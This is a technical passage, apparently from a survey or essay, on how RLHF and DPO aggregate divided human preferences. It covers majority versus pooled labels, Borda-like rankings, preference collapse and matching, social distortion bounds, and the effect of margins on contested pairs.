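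The majority label produces a lopsided result even at λ = 1, where optimization adds no sharpening, while pooled labels produce one only when λ is small. The middle column shows a different bias. At λ = 1 the model mostly gives the answer that four people wanted, because it was already more likely to give that answer before anyone voted.

DPO has the same optimum with pooled labels. With a majority label, its loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less probable, whatever the value of λ, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point does not limit how far the model moves.

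These percentages describe the exact optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. They also depend on the scale of the rewards as well as λ, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. So 98% is not a forecast for any particular model. But Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) did find the effect in a small experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population split 3 to 2 between blue and red. After standard RLHF, the model almost never said red.

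For the arithmetic pair, sharpening is what a developer wants. The vote odds are 9 to 1, and at λ = 0.1 the model would give the wrong answer about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

### When there are more than two responses

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, which it uses in every comparison. A model trained on pooled labels may therefore fail to reproduce the vote shares, even with unlimited data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, in which two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Matching the vote share for any one pair requires a score gap of log 2, but the three gaps around the loop must add up to zero. The best the model can do is score all three responses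 equally and predict a 50:50 split for every pair.

What pooled labels do preserve is each response's average win rate. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an idealized case, in which the vote shares for all pairs are known and every response can have any score. Take a response y and compare it with another response z. The net push on the score of y is the actual vote share minus the predicted one, P(y preferred to z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit these pushes cancel, so

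average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of y, its chance of winning against a randomly drawn response. (Comparing a response with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) The left-hand side depends on y only through its reward r(y) and rises with it. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, so training on pooled labels produces exactly the same ranking as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method.

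Majority labels replace every vote share with 0 or 1. A response's average win rate then becomes the share of head-to-head majority votes it wins, which is its *Copeland score*.

The two rankings can differ. Suppose the necklace prompt has a third response, a very long list that everyone considers worse than the long one. The six annotators who like brevity rank the responses short, long, very long. The other four rank them long, very long, short.

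| Response | Votes won against the other two | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 |
| Long | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 |
| Very long | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 |

Training on majority labels ranks the short answer first, although, as with a single pair, no finite lead fits best. Training on pooled labels ranks the long answer first. With the very long answer's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for the short answer and 1.55 for the long one. This reward model predicts that 42% of people prefer the short answer to the long one, but 60% actually do. From even starting odds and with λ = 0.1, the language model would give the long answer about 95% of the time.

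So training on pooled labels does not always lead to the majority's choice. Here the answer that lost the direct vote wins almost every time, because of a third answer that is nobody's favourite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested an example with the same structure, using colours. When they added green to the choice between red and blue, without changing anyone's view of the other two, their model switched from blue to red with probability close to 1. They also tested a population with a cycle like the one above, in which no colour deserved to win. The model chose green every time, apparently because of small accidents of training.

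Their proposed replacement, the maximal lottery, chooses a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution would beat in a majority vote. In the three-colour test it restored blue, but it produced blue almost every time, so it respected the majority while giving the other 40% almost no share of the answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) similarly observes that Nash learning, a closely related method, puts all its probability on the pairwise-majority winner when there is one.

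The long answer wins under Borda because everybody ranks it first or second, while four people rank the short answer last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda generally rewards responses many people find acceptable and marks down polarizing ones. Critics complain that it therefore favours bland compromises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that both sides will be dissatisfied, majorities because a style they strongly prefer is diluted and small groups because their preferences are smoothed away. It adds that contributors who understand the rule could influence the outcome by how they label. These are predictions from voting theory rather than measurements of deployed models.

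Whether a compromise is good for users depends on how much each side cares, which is part of the question of lost average benefit. A more immediate problem is that whether a response counts as "broadly acceptable" depends on the list of candidates. Developers usually sample candidates from a language model, which may produce many variants of one answer. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The remedy assumes that similar responses have similar vote shares, and someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

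The match with Borda also depends on each response having a score that can vary independently of the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that classical Borda always respects a unanimous preference, though it can overrule a majority in a direct comparison. Real reward models share parameters across all responses, so they can violate even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with linear scores can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. Borda and Copeland are therefore best treated as approximate descriptions of what a large reward model learns.

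### What reward models do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much reward models reflect disagreement. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with pooled labels. They then recorded the probability that each reward model assigned to the response it scored higher in pairs held back from training, where 0.5 means no preference.

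| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, pooled labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Sharply contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

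No annotator rejected the majority's choice in the agreed pairs. Some of the contested pairs were sharply contested, meaning that annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

On MultiPref, the model trained with majority labels was slightly more confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Training with pooled labels lowered confidence on every type of pair but left it nearly equal on these two, at 0.663 and 0.669. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower on contested pairs, as expected, but the difference was smaller for sharply contested pairs. Those groups contain only 74 and 69 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the helpfulness ratings directly. With majority labels, the predicted ratings of the two responses differed by 0.811 points on agreed pairs and 0.834 on sharply contested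 ones, compared with 0.676 and 0.692 with pooled labels.

All the models were less decisive on ties, so they had evidently learned something about when two responses are equally good. But they treated pairs that people disagreed about much like pairs with a clear winner.

The calculation for a single pair predicts that pooled labels should do better than this. They probably fall short because the reward model has to score a new pair from its text alone. If it has learned that detail usually raises a response's score, it will add the same amount whether or not the prompt divides people. So even when the training data keeps every label, the model may not learn to predict which new prompts will split the vote.

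Zhang and colleagues then tested whether small reward gaps identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a sharply contested pair has a smaller reward gap than an agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, their Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with pooled labels. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489. Two larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400.

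The text does contain some information about which pairs are contested. A reward model that predicted both an average reward and its spread across annotators reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at predicting individual choices. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results are still too low to identify individual contested pairs reliably, but they show that other models can learn some of the information that a single reward score misses.

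Developers often evaluate the finished model with another language model as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern there. On MultiPref, a widely used judging prompt produced a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of contested pairs and 76.0% of sharply contested ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 65.0%. Agreed ties produced a winner less often, in 42.6% of cases on MultiPref and 51.9% on HelpSteer2.

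A judge asked to predict the majority's choice should name a winner when the vote is 3 to 1. But if developers take the verdict as a measure of quality, the judge penalizes reasonable ways of handling disagreement. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations received an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user what they meant.

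Zhang and colleagues also looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, and then read them. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. Six prompts involved a model that asked for clarification, and it lost five times. The sample is tiny, but a model trained to ask first would score lower on prompts like these. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general capability benchmarks. That would stop the unfair penalties, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how well a model handles disagreement.

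### Preference collapse and preference matching

Even with a perfect reward model, the trained model can virtually ignore a minority preference, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*. Small values of λ make this more likely, but they are mainly concerned with the effect of the starting model. At λ = 1, the trained odds are the vote odds multiplied by the starting odds. So if the starting model almost never produces one of two responses, the trained model will almost never produce it either, even if people are evenly split. Replacing the KL penalty with other standard measures of distance from the starting model does not remove this bias.

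Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models are by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a smaller Meta model, one response was very often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest length may be responsible. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that models build text from), so a long response tends to have a far lower probability than a short one.

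This explanation also means that lopsided odds between two exact texts do not establish that a model has stopped giving one kind of answer. A particular 356-word answer about necklaces is vastly less likely than a particular 53-word answer, but there are so many more possible long answers that a model could still give long answers half of the time.

Their remedy, *preference matching*, starts from the desired result. Each response should have a probability proportional to e^r, which for the length pair means 60% short and 40% long. Suppose training maximises the average of r + R(π), where R is an unknown bonus that depends on a response's own probability. At the optimum, every response must satisfy

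r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

The desired result also requires r = log π + constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants each add a fixed amount to the average, so they do not affect which model is best. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy of the model's responses. So the developer should maximise average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. The proof also shows that no other bonus of this kind gives the desired result. It assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

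The pure version produced poor text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token. For OPT-1.3B, it was about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with preference matching, and some of the preference-matching output no longer read like natural language. Rewarding entropy encourages every kind of variety, and most possible strings of tokens are nonsense. The reward model, which learned from sensible responses, may not score nonsense low enough to exclude it.

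They therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus where the starting model's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty where it is below. They describe the threshold as applying to whole responses, and they prove that matching holds among the responses above it. But they tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and almost no response of a hundred tokens has a probability that high. The experiments presumably applied the rule token by token, which the proof does not directly cover.

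To evaluate the method, they trained both models on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the language model's relative probabilities for pairs of generated responses were from those implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B.

Those are the largest improvements for each model. Across the three settings of λ, the best threshold reduced the divergence by 13% to 30% for Llama-2-7B and by 19% to 41% for OPT-1.3B. The 41% reduction comes from a run with λ = 0.1, in which the rewards were divided by λ before they were matched. That division turns a 60% vote share into a target of 98%. The model may have matched its target more closely, but the target already contained most of the majority bias.

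The Llama run with the 29% improvement also had side effects. Average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses that were already likely. Nobody voted to more than double the length, and this is a substantial change for people who disagree about how long responses should be.

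Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and that their criterion for natural text is somewhat arbitrary. A larger limitation is that the method matches the reward model, not the annotators. If the reward model is as confident on contested pairs as Zhang and colleagues' reward models were, matching it perfectly will still misrepresent how the annotators voted.

Slocum and colleagues offer a more flexible version, Soft Preference Learning. They note that the KL penalty does two jobs at once, since it encourages variety and also keeps the model close to its starting point. Their method gives each job its own weight. Write h for the weight on entropy and c for the weight on the starting model. The optimum is then

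π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B))^(c/h) × e^(d/h)

Setting both weights to λ gives the ordinary formula. With h = 1 and c = 0.1, the vote odds stay at 1.5 and the starting odds shrink towards even. A model that initially favoured the long necklace answer by 10 to 1 would then give the short one 54% of the time, compared with 13% under an ordinary penalty of λ = 1. The method also has a DPO-style loss, so it needs no separate reward model.

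In tests with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, Soft Preference Learning gave more varied responses for the same loss of quality than the usual approach of raising the randomness of each token. With 128 attempts at the hardest problems in a grade-school mathematics set, it beat standard DPO by 10%, though DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions also tracked accuracy more closely. These tests mostly concern variety and correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about how fairly a model would represent a divided population.

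Quality declined when the entropy weight was high, and Slocum and colleagues got their best results between standard training and proportional representation. They suggest that noisy labels are one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one of their training datasets, and much of that disagreement may be random, in which case favouring the majority removes errors. But the entropy weight is the same for every prompt, so at h = 1 and with even starting odds, a model that reproduced the 6 to 4 split on necklaces would also give 112 as the answer to 17 times 6, which is wrong, one time in ten.

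## Social distortion: how much average benefit is lost

A vote counts the same whether the voter gains a lot or almost nothing from the winning answer. Social distortion measures how much this can reduce the average benefit.

The measure comes from voting theory. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein compared the winner of an election with the candidate who would have given voters the highest total utility, and asked how far apart the two could be if the voting rule uses only rankings. They can often be very far apart, because a ranking shows that a voter prefers one candidate to another but not how strongly. With m candidates, the loss under any deterministic voting rule can grow with m², even if each voter's utilities must add up to 1, and under the Borda rule the loss has no finite limit.

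Gölz and colleagues adapted the measure to alignment and replaced the rankings with noisy comparisons. In their setting, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response to a prompt and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same choice sharpness β for everyone. The annotators are a random sample of the users, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, so any remaining loss is not sampling error.

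Write U(x) for the average utility of response x across users. The average utility of a model is the average of U over the responses it gives. The distortion of a training method is then

distortion = worst case over populations of (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained model)

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best model, while a distortion of 2 means that for some population it delivers half of the available benefit. If a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the numerator covers only models that stay equally close, and the worst case is taken over starting models as well as populations.

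Because people's choices are noisy, how often someone picks one answer over another gives some information about how much they gain from it. The more they gain, the more consistently they pick it. But pooled comparisons mix many people's frequencies together, which makes this information harder to recover.

### A tied vote with unequal stakes

Suppose β = 5 and the users fall into two groups:

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
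|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| All users | 100% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50% |

The vote is tied, but A gives users about 2.5 times as much utility on average. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. A difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 99%. A utility difference ten times as large therefore has only about four times the effect on the vote, so four people with a slight preference for B can cancel out one person whose preference for A is ten times as strong.

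More comparisons of this kind do not help. If the two responses are swapped, so that a fifth of users strongly prefer B and the rest slightly prefer A, the population still splits 50:50. When each user answers only once, the answers from both populations are equivalent to fair coin flips, so a method that settles on A for the first population will also settle on A for the second, where it is the wrong choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for any model of choice in which the probability of choosing a response is not linear in the utility difference.

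Asking each person about the same pair several times can help tell the two populations apart. In this example, two answers per person are not enough because both populations still produce identical patterns. With three independent answers, 23.8% of people would pick A every time and 19.3% would pick B every time, and these percentages would be reversed in the swapped population.

No fixed number of repeats works for every population, however. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs, for any given number, two populations that produce the same data but whose average utilities rank the responses in opposite orders. Write q for one person's chance of choosing A. Three answers per person reveal the population averages of q, q² and q³, and each further answer adds one more power. The average utility difference depends on log(q / (1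 − q)), which no finite list of powers reproduces exactly. (The theorem by Ge and colleagues about two linked comparisons per person does not help, because it takes the strength of people's tastes as fixed.)

With two responses and β = 5, a response that wins more than about 63% of the vote must also have the higher average utility. In the most misleading population at that threshold, about a quarter of users get 1 more unit of utility from the losing response, and three quarters get about 0.35 more from the winner. The winner in the arithmetic pair gets 90% of the vote, well above the threshold.

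In the length pair, the short answer can win 60% of the vote and still have the lower average utility. This happens if 73% of users get 0.3 from the short answer and nothing from the long one, while 27% get 1 from the long answer and nothing from the short one. The average utility is then 0.22 for the short answer and 0.27 for the long one. The vote share needed to rule this out depends heavily on β, rising from barely above 50% at β = 1 to about 74% at β = 10.

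### How large the loss can get

Gölz and colleagues turn the tied vote into a limit on every training method. They replace B with many responses that every user values equally, then shrink the majority's utility for those responses towards zero, reducing the minority's share so that all votes stay tied. A method that sees only ties has to guess which response is the special one, and with enough responses it will almost always miss. The ratio of average utilities approaches

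K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. No method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion. The large number of responses matters. With only A and B to choose from, a developer could give each half of the time, for an average utility of 0.140, and the ratio would be just 1.43.

If each user makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might identify the special response from patterns within each user's answers. Even then, the limit holds for any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response, and most reasonable voting rules do this.

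Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion lies within the following ranges:

| β | Best possible guarantee (K) | RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

For large β, K is close to β/2, and the range for RLHF runs from about β to β²/4. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

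The upper end of the range comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines, because a straight-line function of utilities depends only on their averages. For utilities between 0 and 1, the vote share of x against y satisfies

(vote share of x) − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − s × U(y)), where s = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and s is its average slope between 0 and β. If x at least ties with y, the left side is not negative, so U(y) is at most K times U(x), where K = 1/(4s). A model that at least ties with the best alternative therefore has a distortion of at most K, and Nash learning meets this limit.

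RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Against randomly drawn opponents, its winner does at least as well as the best response, but it may lose to the best response in a direct comparison. The proof therefore compares both responses with the average opponent, which introduces a second factor of K into the bound.

The lower end comes from an example that relies on this weakness. One small group loves B and likes A, another small group loves only A, and everyone else slightly prefers C. A has the highest average utility and ties with B in a direct vote, while C narrowly beats B. If nearly all the responses that developers draw for comparison are B, C gets the highest Borda score, although hardly anyone gains much from it.

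Distortion gets worse as people choose more consistently, that is, as β grows. When β is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so adding up votes adds up the stakes almost correctly, although a precise estimate takes many more votes. When β is very large, everyone votes for the response that is better for them, and the votes no longer reflect how much better it is.

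To set a value for β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6 and K ≈ 2.34. The 1% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the severity of the problem depends on it.

The same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Another model on the list could be several times more useful to the average user than the one at the top. Gölz and colleagues also worry that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend on which models are paired for comparison.

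### When a tiny minority's favourite wins

With a KL penalty, even the β² limit disappears, and the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The example behind this result also shows how distortion differs from majority bias. Here is a version with β = 5:

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
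| All users | 100% | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

C is by far the best response. But suppose the starting model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C, and the KL penalty keeps C rare. The choice is then between A and B. A has 6.5 times the average utility of B and would win 71% of a direct vote.

RLHF can still choose B. Suppose 99% of the responses that developers draw for comparison are C, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how each does against C. The majority picks A over C 1.8% of the time and B over C 0.7% of the time. These rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points because the majority likes both options much less than C. The minority picks B over C 99.3% of the time and has no preference between A and C. Across both groups, B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.2%. B therefore gets the higher score, and if λ is small enough, the trained model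 gives B almost every time.

So a method can have high distortion even when it favours a minority, as it does here by siding with 3% of users against 97%. The potential loss was also large in the tied vote, where there was no majority to favour.

The loss grows exponentially because the tails of the logistic curve are exponentially thin. At β = 10, a minority of about one user in 2,200 is enough to make RLHF rank the minority's favourite higher, and the average utilities of A and B then differ by a factor of 220.

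The example is also extreme in other ways. Annotators spend nearly all their time judging a response that the model will never give. At β = 5, the score gap between B and A is only about 0.05, so with λ = 0.1 the model would give B 62% of the time. Reaching 99% requires λ = 0.01, and C must then start with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁴⁴, or its much higher score would lead the model to give C.

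Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. They prove that its distortion has no limit, whatever the value of β, if developers can choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to the exponential result and analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. They focus on the mismatch between the training data and the starting model's own outputs, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is best read as a warning about training on comparisons that are very different from the model's own answers.

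### Worst cases and real populations

Populations that produce the worst distortion tend to look artificial. For classical voting, *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) proves that the worst case always occurs in some population where each voter values a number of their top choices equally and gets nothing from the rest. The minorities in the examples above have all-or-nothing preferences of this kind.

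*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses real choices in four areas to estimate losses. It fits a separate preference model to each participant and calculates how everyone would fare under different training methods. One method picks a participant at random for each question and does what that person would do. RLHF is equivalent to this method if annotators never make mistakes, all annotators label equally often, and the trained model chooses between two responses with the probability that the reward gap implies.

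| Choices about | Share of achievable benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. In theory, the random-participant method can lose nearly all of the average benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that this pattern did not generally arise in their data.

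These figures are a limited guide to ordinary RLHF. They measure the loss from matching vote shares, without the sharpening that a small λ adds, and they count only the improvement over a coin flip between the two responses. For the length pair with equal stakes, matching the vote share instead of always giving the short answer loses 80% of that improvement, but only 2% of total utility.

The average also does not show who bears the loss. Benefits varied widely among the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data. Even with the model that had the highest average benefit, some people did worse than they would have with a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can prevent such harm by setting a minimum benefit for each person. The best model then maximises a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

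This protection lowered the average benefit, and most of the loss came from accommodating a small number of people. The evidence about particular individuals is weak. When the researchers estimated each person's effect on everyone else from two random halves of the chatbot data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The preference models behind all the chatbot figures correctly predicted about 75% of choices not used to train them.

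### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Calculating distortion involves adding up different people's utilities, so it needs a common scale. The tied-vote example depends entirely on that scale. Its majority gets a utility of 0.1 from its favourite response, while its minority gets 1. If everyone's favourite counted as 1, B would be the better response, with an average utility of 0.8 compared with 0.2 for A.

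The numbers are unequal because most users pick B only 62% of the time, which suggests they don't care much. But this inference works only if everyone has the same β. Suppose one person picks the short necklace answer 73% of the time and another picks it 92%. If β = 5 for both, their utility differences are 0.2 and 0.5. But they could equally well have the same utility difference, with the second person having a higher β because they read more carefully. Only the product of β and the utility difference affects what people choose, so we can't tell from comparisons which explanation is right. The individual preference models of Wojtowicz and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

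Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding utilities by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem supports using a sum but doesn't determine the weights, and people who disagree about the scale are disagreeing about those weights.

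A ratio of average utilities also needs a meaningful zero. If every response in the tied vote is instead worth at least 0.5 to everyone, all utility differences are halved, and β is doubled to 10, people's choices stay the same. But the average utilities become 0.599 and 0.540, so their ratio falls from 2.48 to 1.11. Whether a distortion of 2.5 is alarming therefore depends on whether zero utility means a useless answer or the worst of several good ones, which the comparisons don't show.

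### Whether the average is the right goal

Even with an agreed scale, some people would reject average utility as the standard. In the tied vote, always giving A yields the highest average utility but leaves 80% of users with nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe a milder case, in which one response gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first response.

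For the tied vote, a model maximises Nash welfare by giving A 19.9% of the time, which is the minority's share of the population. Its average utility is 0.104, little more than half of the 0.199 available. That is a serious loss by the standard of average utility, but the right answer for someone who wants every group to get something. Nash welfare also avoids part of the scale problem, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant does not change which model is best, though it still requires a meaningful zero.

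Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. The Nash example suggests that even its necessity is open to dispute, because the two goals can require quite different models. One compromise is to keep average utility as the goal but measure it within groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) asks whether the best possible guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

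### What information about intensity adds

A developer who accepts the average as the goal can reduce distortion with graded comparisons. In the tied vote, suppose annotators mark a preference as strong when the utility difference is at least 0.5. Nearly 20% of them would mark a strong preference for A and nobody would mark one for B, which breaks the tie in favor of A, the option with the higher average utility. Annotators may still differ in what they call strong, so graded comparisons don't solve the problem of a common scale.

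*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies such markings in a different branch of the theory. It treats voters and options as points in space and measures how badly each voter does by the distance to the winner. With rankings alone, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of exactly 3. The paper lets voters mark a preference as strong when the preferred option is at most α times as far away as the next one. It gives a rule whose distortion falls well below 3 if all voters have a strong preference near the top of their rankings.

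They also prove limits on the gain. With α = 0.5, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 for two options, 2.2 for five or 2.88 for ten. These numbers are not comparable with those for RLHF, because distances must satisfy constraints that utilities need not. For example, if two options are close to one voter, they must also be close to each other, so another voter can't value one highly and get nothing from the other.

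Asking voters for actual utility values can also reduce distortion. Abbaszadeh and colleagues describe earlier work in which voters rank m options and also answer a few questions about how much particular options are worth to them. With one such question per voter, distortion grows as m rather than m². If the number of questions grows as (log m)², distortion stays below a constant, however many options there are.

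The improvement from marking strong preferences depends on voters marking every preference that qualifies. If marking is optional, the best guarantee returns to 3, because voters with strong preferences may leave them unmarked.

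## What a margin does to a contested pair

Information about how strongly people feel, or how much they agree, affects a model only if training uses it, for example to set a margin for each pair. With pooled labels, no positive margin shrinks a pair's reward gap below the value that matches the vote share. This holds even for a vote-split margin, which is small for contested pairs.

### The best gap for a single pair

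Suppose a fraction p of the labels favour the first response and every label carries the same margin. The average loss is

loss = −p × log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d − m)

Labels for the first response push the gap up with strength p × σ(m − d), and labels for the second push it down with strength (1 − p) × σ(d + m). The loss is lowest where the two balance:

p × σ(m − d) = (1 − p) × σ(d + m)

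Writing out the logistic functions turns this into

p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(d − m)) / (1 + e^(−d − m))

Without a margin, the right-hand side is e^d, so the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)) and the model reproduces the vote share. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds for all pairs at once if each gap can vary freely, and that the best gap is infinite for a unanimous vote.

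Suppose the first response has the majority, so d is positive. Raising m lowers the right-hand side from e^d towards 1, so d must increase for that side to match the vote odds again. Any positive margin therefore widens the gap. If the vote is exactly tied (p = 0.5), the two sides match at d = 0, so the margin creates no gap.

A shared margin also can't change which response scores higher. At d = 0 the two pushes are p × σ(m) and (1 − p) × σ(m), so the larger group's push is stronger whatever the margin. The loss has a single minimum, so it must lie on the majority's side.

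With R for the vote odds p / (1 − p), the exact solution is

e^d = [R − 1 + √((R − 1)² + 4R × e^(−2m))] / (2e^(−m))

The vote-split margin in *Beyond the Binary* is the distance of the vote count from an even split, divided by its largest possible value. In terms of the vote share this is

m = |2p − 1|

which gives 0.2 for the length pair and 0.8 for the arithmetic pair. The table compares it with no margin and with a uniform margin of 1.

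| Pair | Margin | Best gap | Predicted share for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 6 to 4 | none | 0.405 | 60.0% |
| Length, 6 to 4 | vote-split, 0.2 | 0.450 | 61.1% |
| Length, 6 to 4 | uniform, 1 | 0.732 | 67.5% |
| Arithmetic, 9 to 1 | none | 2.197 | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic, 9 to 1 | vote-split, 0.8 | 2.907 | 94.8% |
| Arithmetic, 9 to 1 | uniform, 1 | 3.098 | 95.7% |

The vote-split margin slightly exaggerates the preference in the length pair compared with no margin, but much less than the uniform margin does. Its main effect is on the arithmetic pair, where it raises the learned preference well above the vote share.

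A small margin m widens the gap by roughly (2p − 1) × m, so even a uniform margin has less effect on a contested pair than on an agreed one. The vote-split margin sets m to 2p − 1, which widens the gap by roughly (2p − 1)². This approximation gives 0.04 for the length pair and 0.64 for the arithmetic pair; the exact values are 0.04 and 0.71.

The stated aim of *Beyond the Binary* is to predict the fraction of users who prefer each response. For a single pair with pooled labels, predicting that fraction already minimizes the ordinary loss, and a margin can only move the prediction away from it. Any case for the vote-split margin must therefore rest on situations where developers don't have pooled labels or the network can't fit them.

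(The word "margin" does not always mean a subtraction. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" for a loss that multiplies each pair's term by 1, 3 or 10. If the labels on both sides of a pair carry the same multiplier, it cancels out of the balance and the best gap stays at the log-odds.)

### Where the exaggeration comes from

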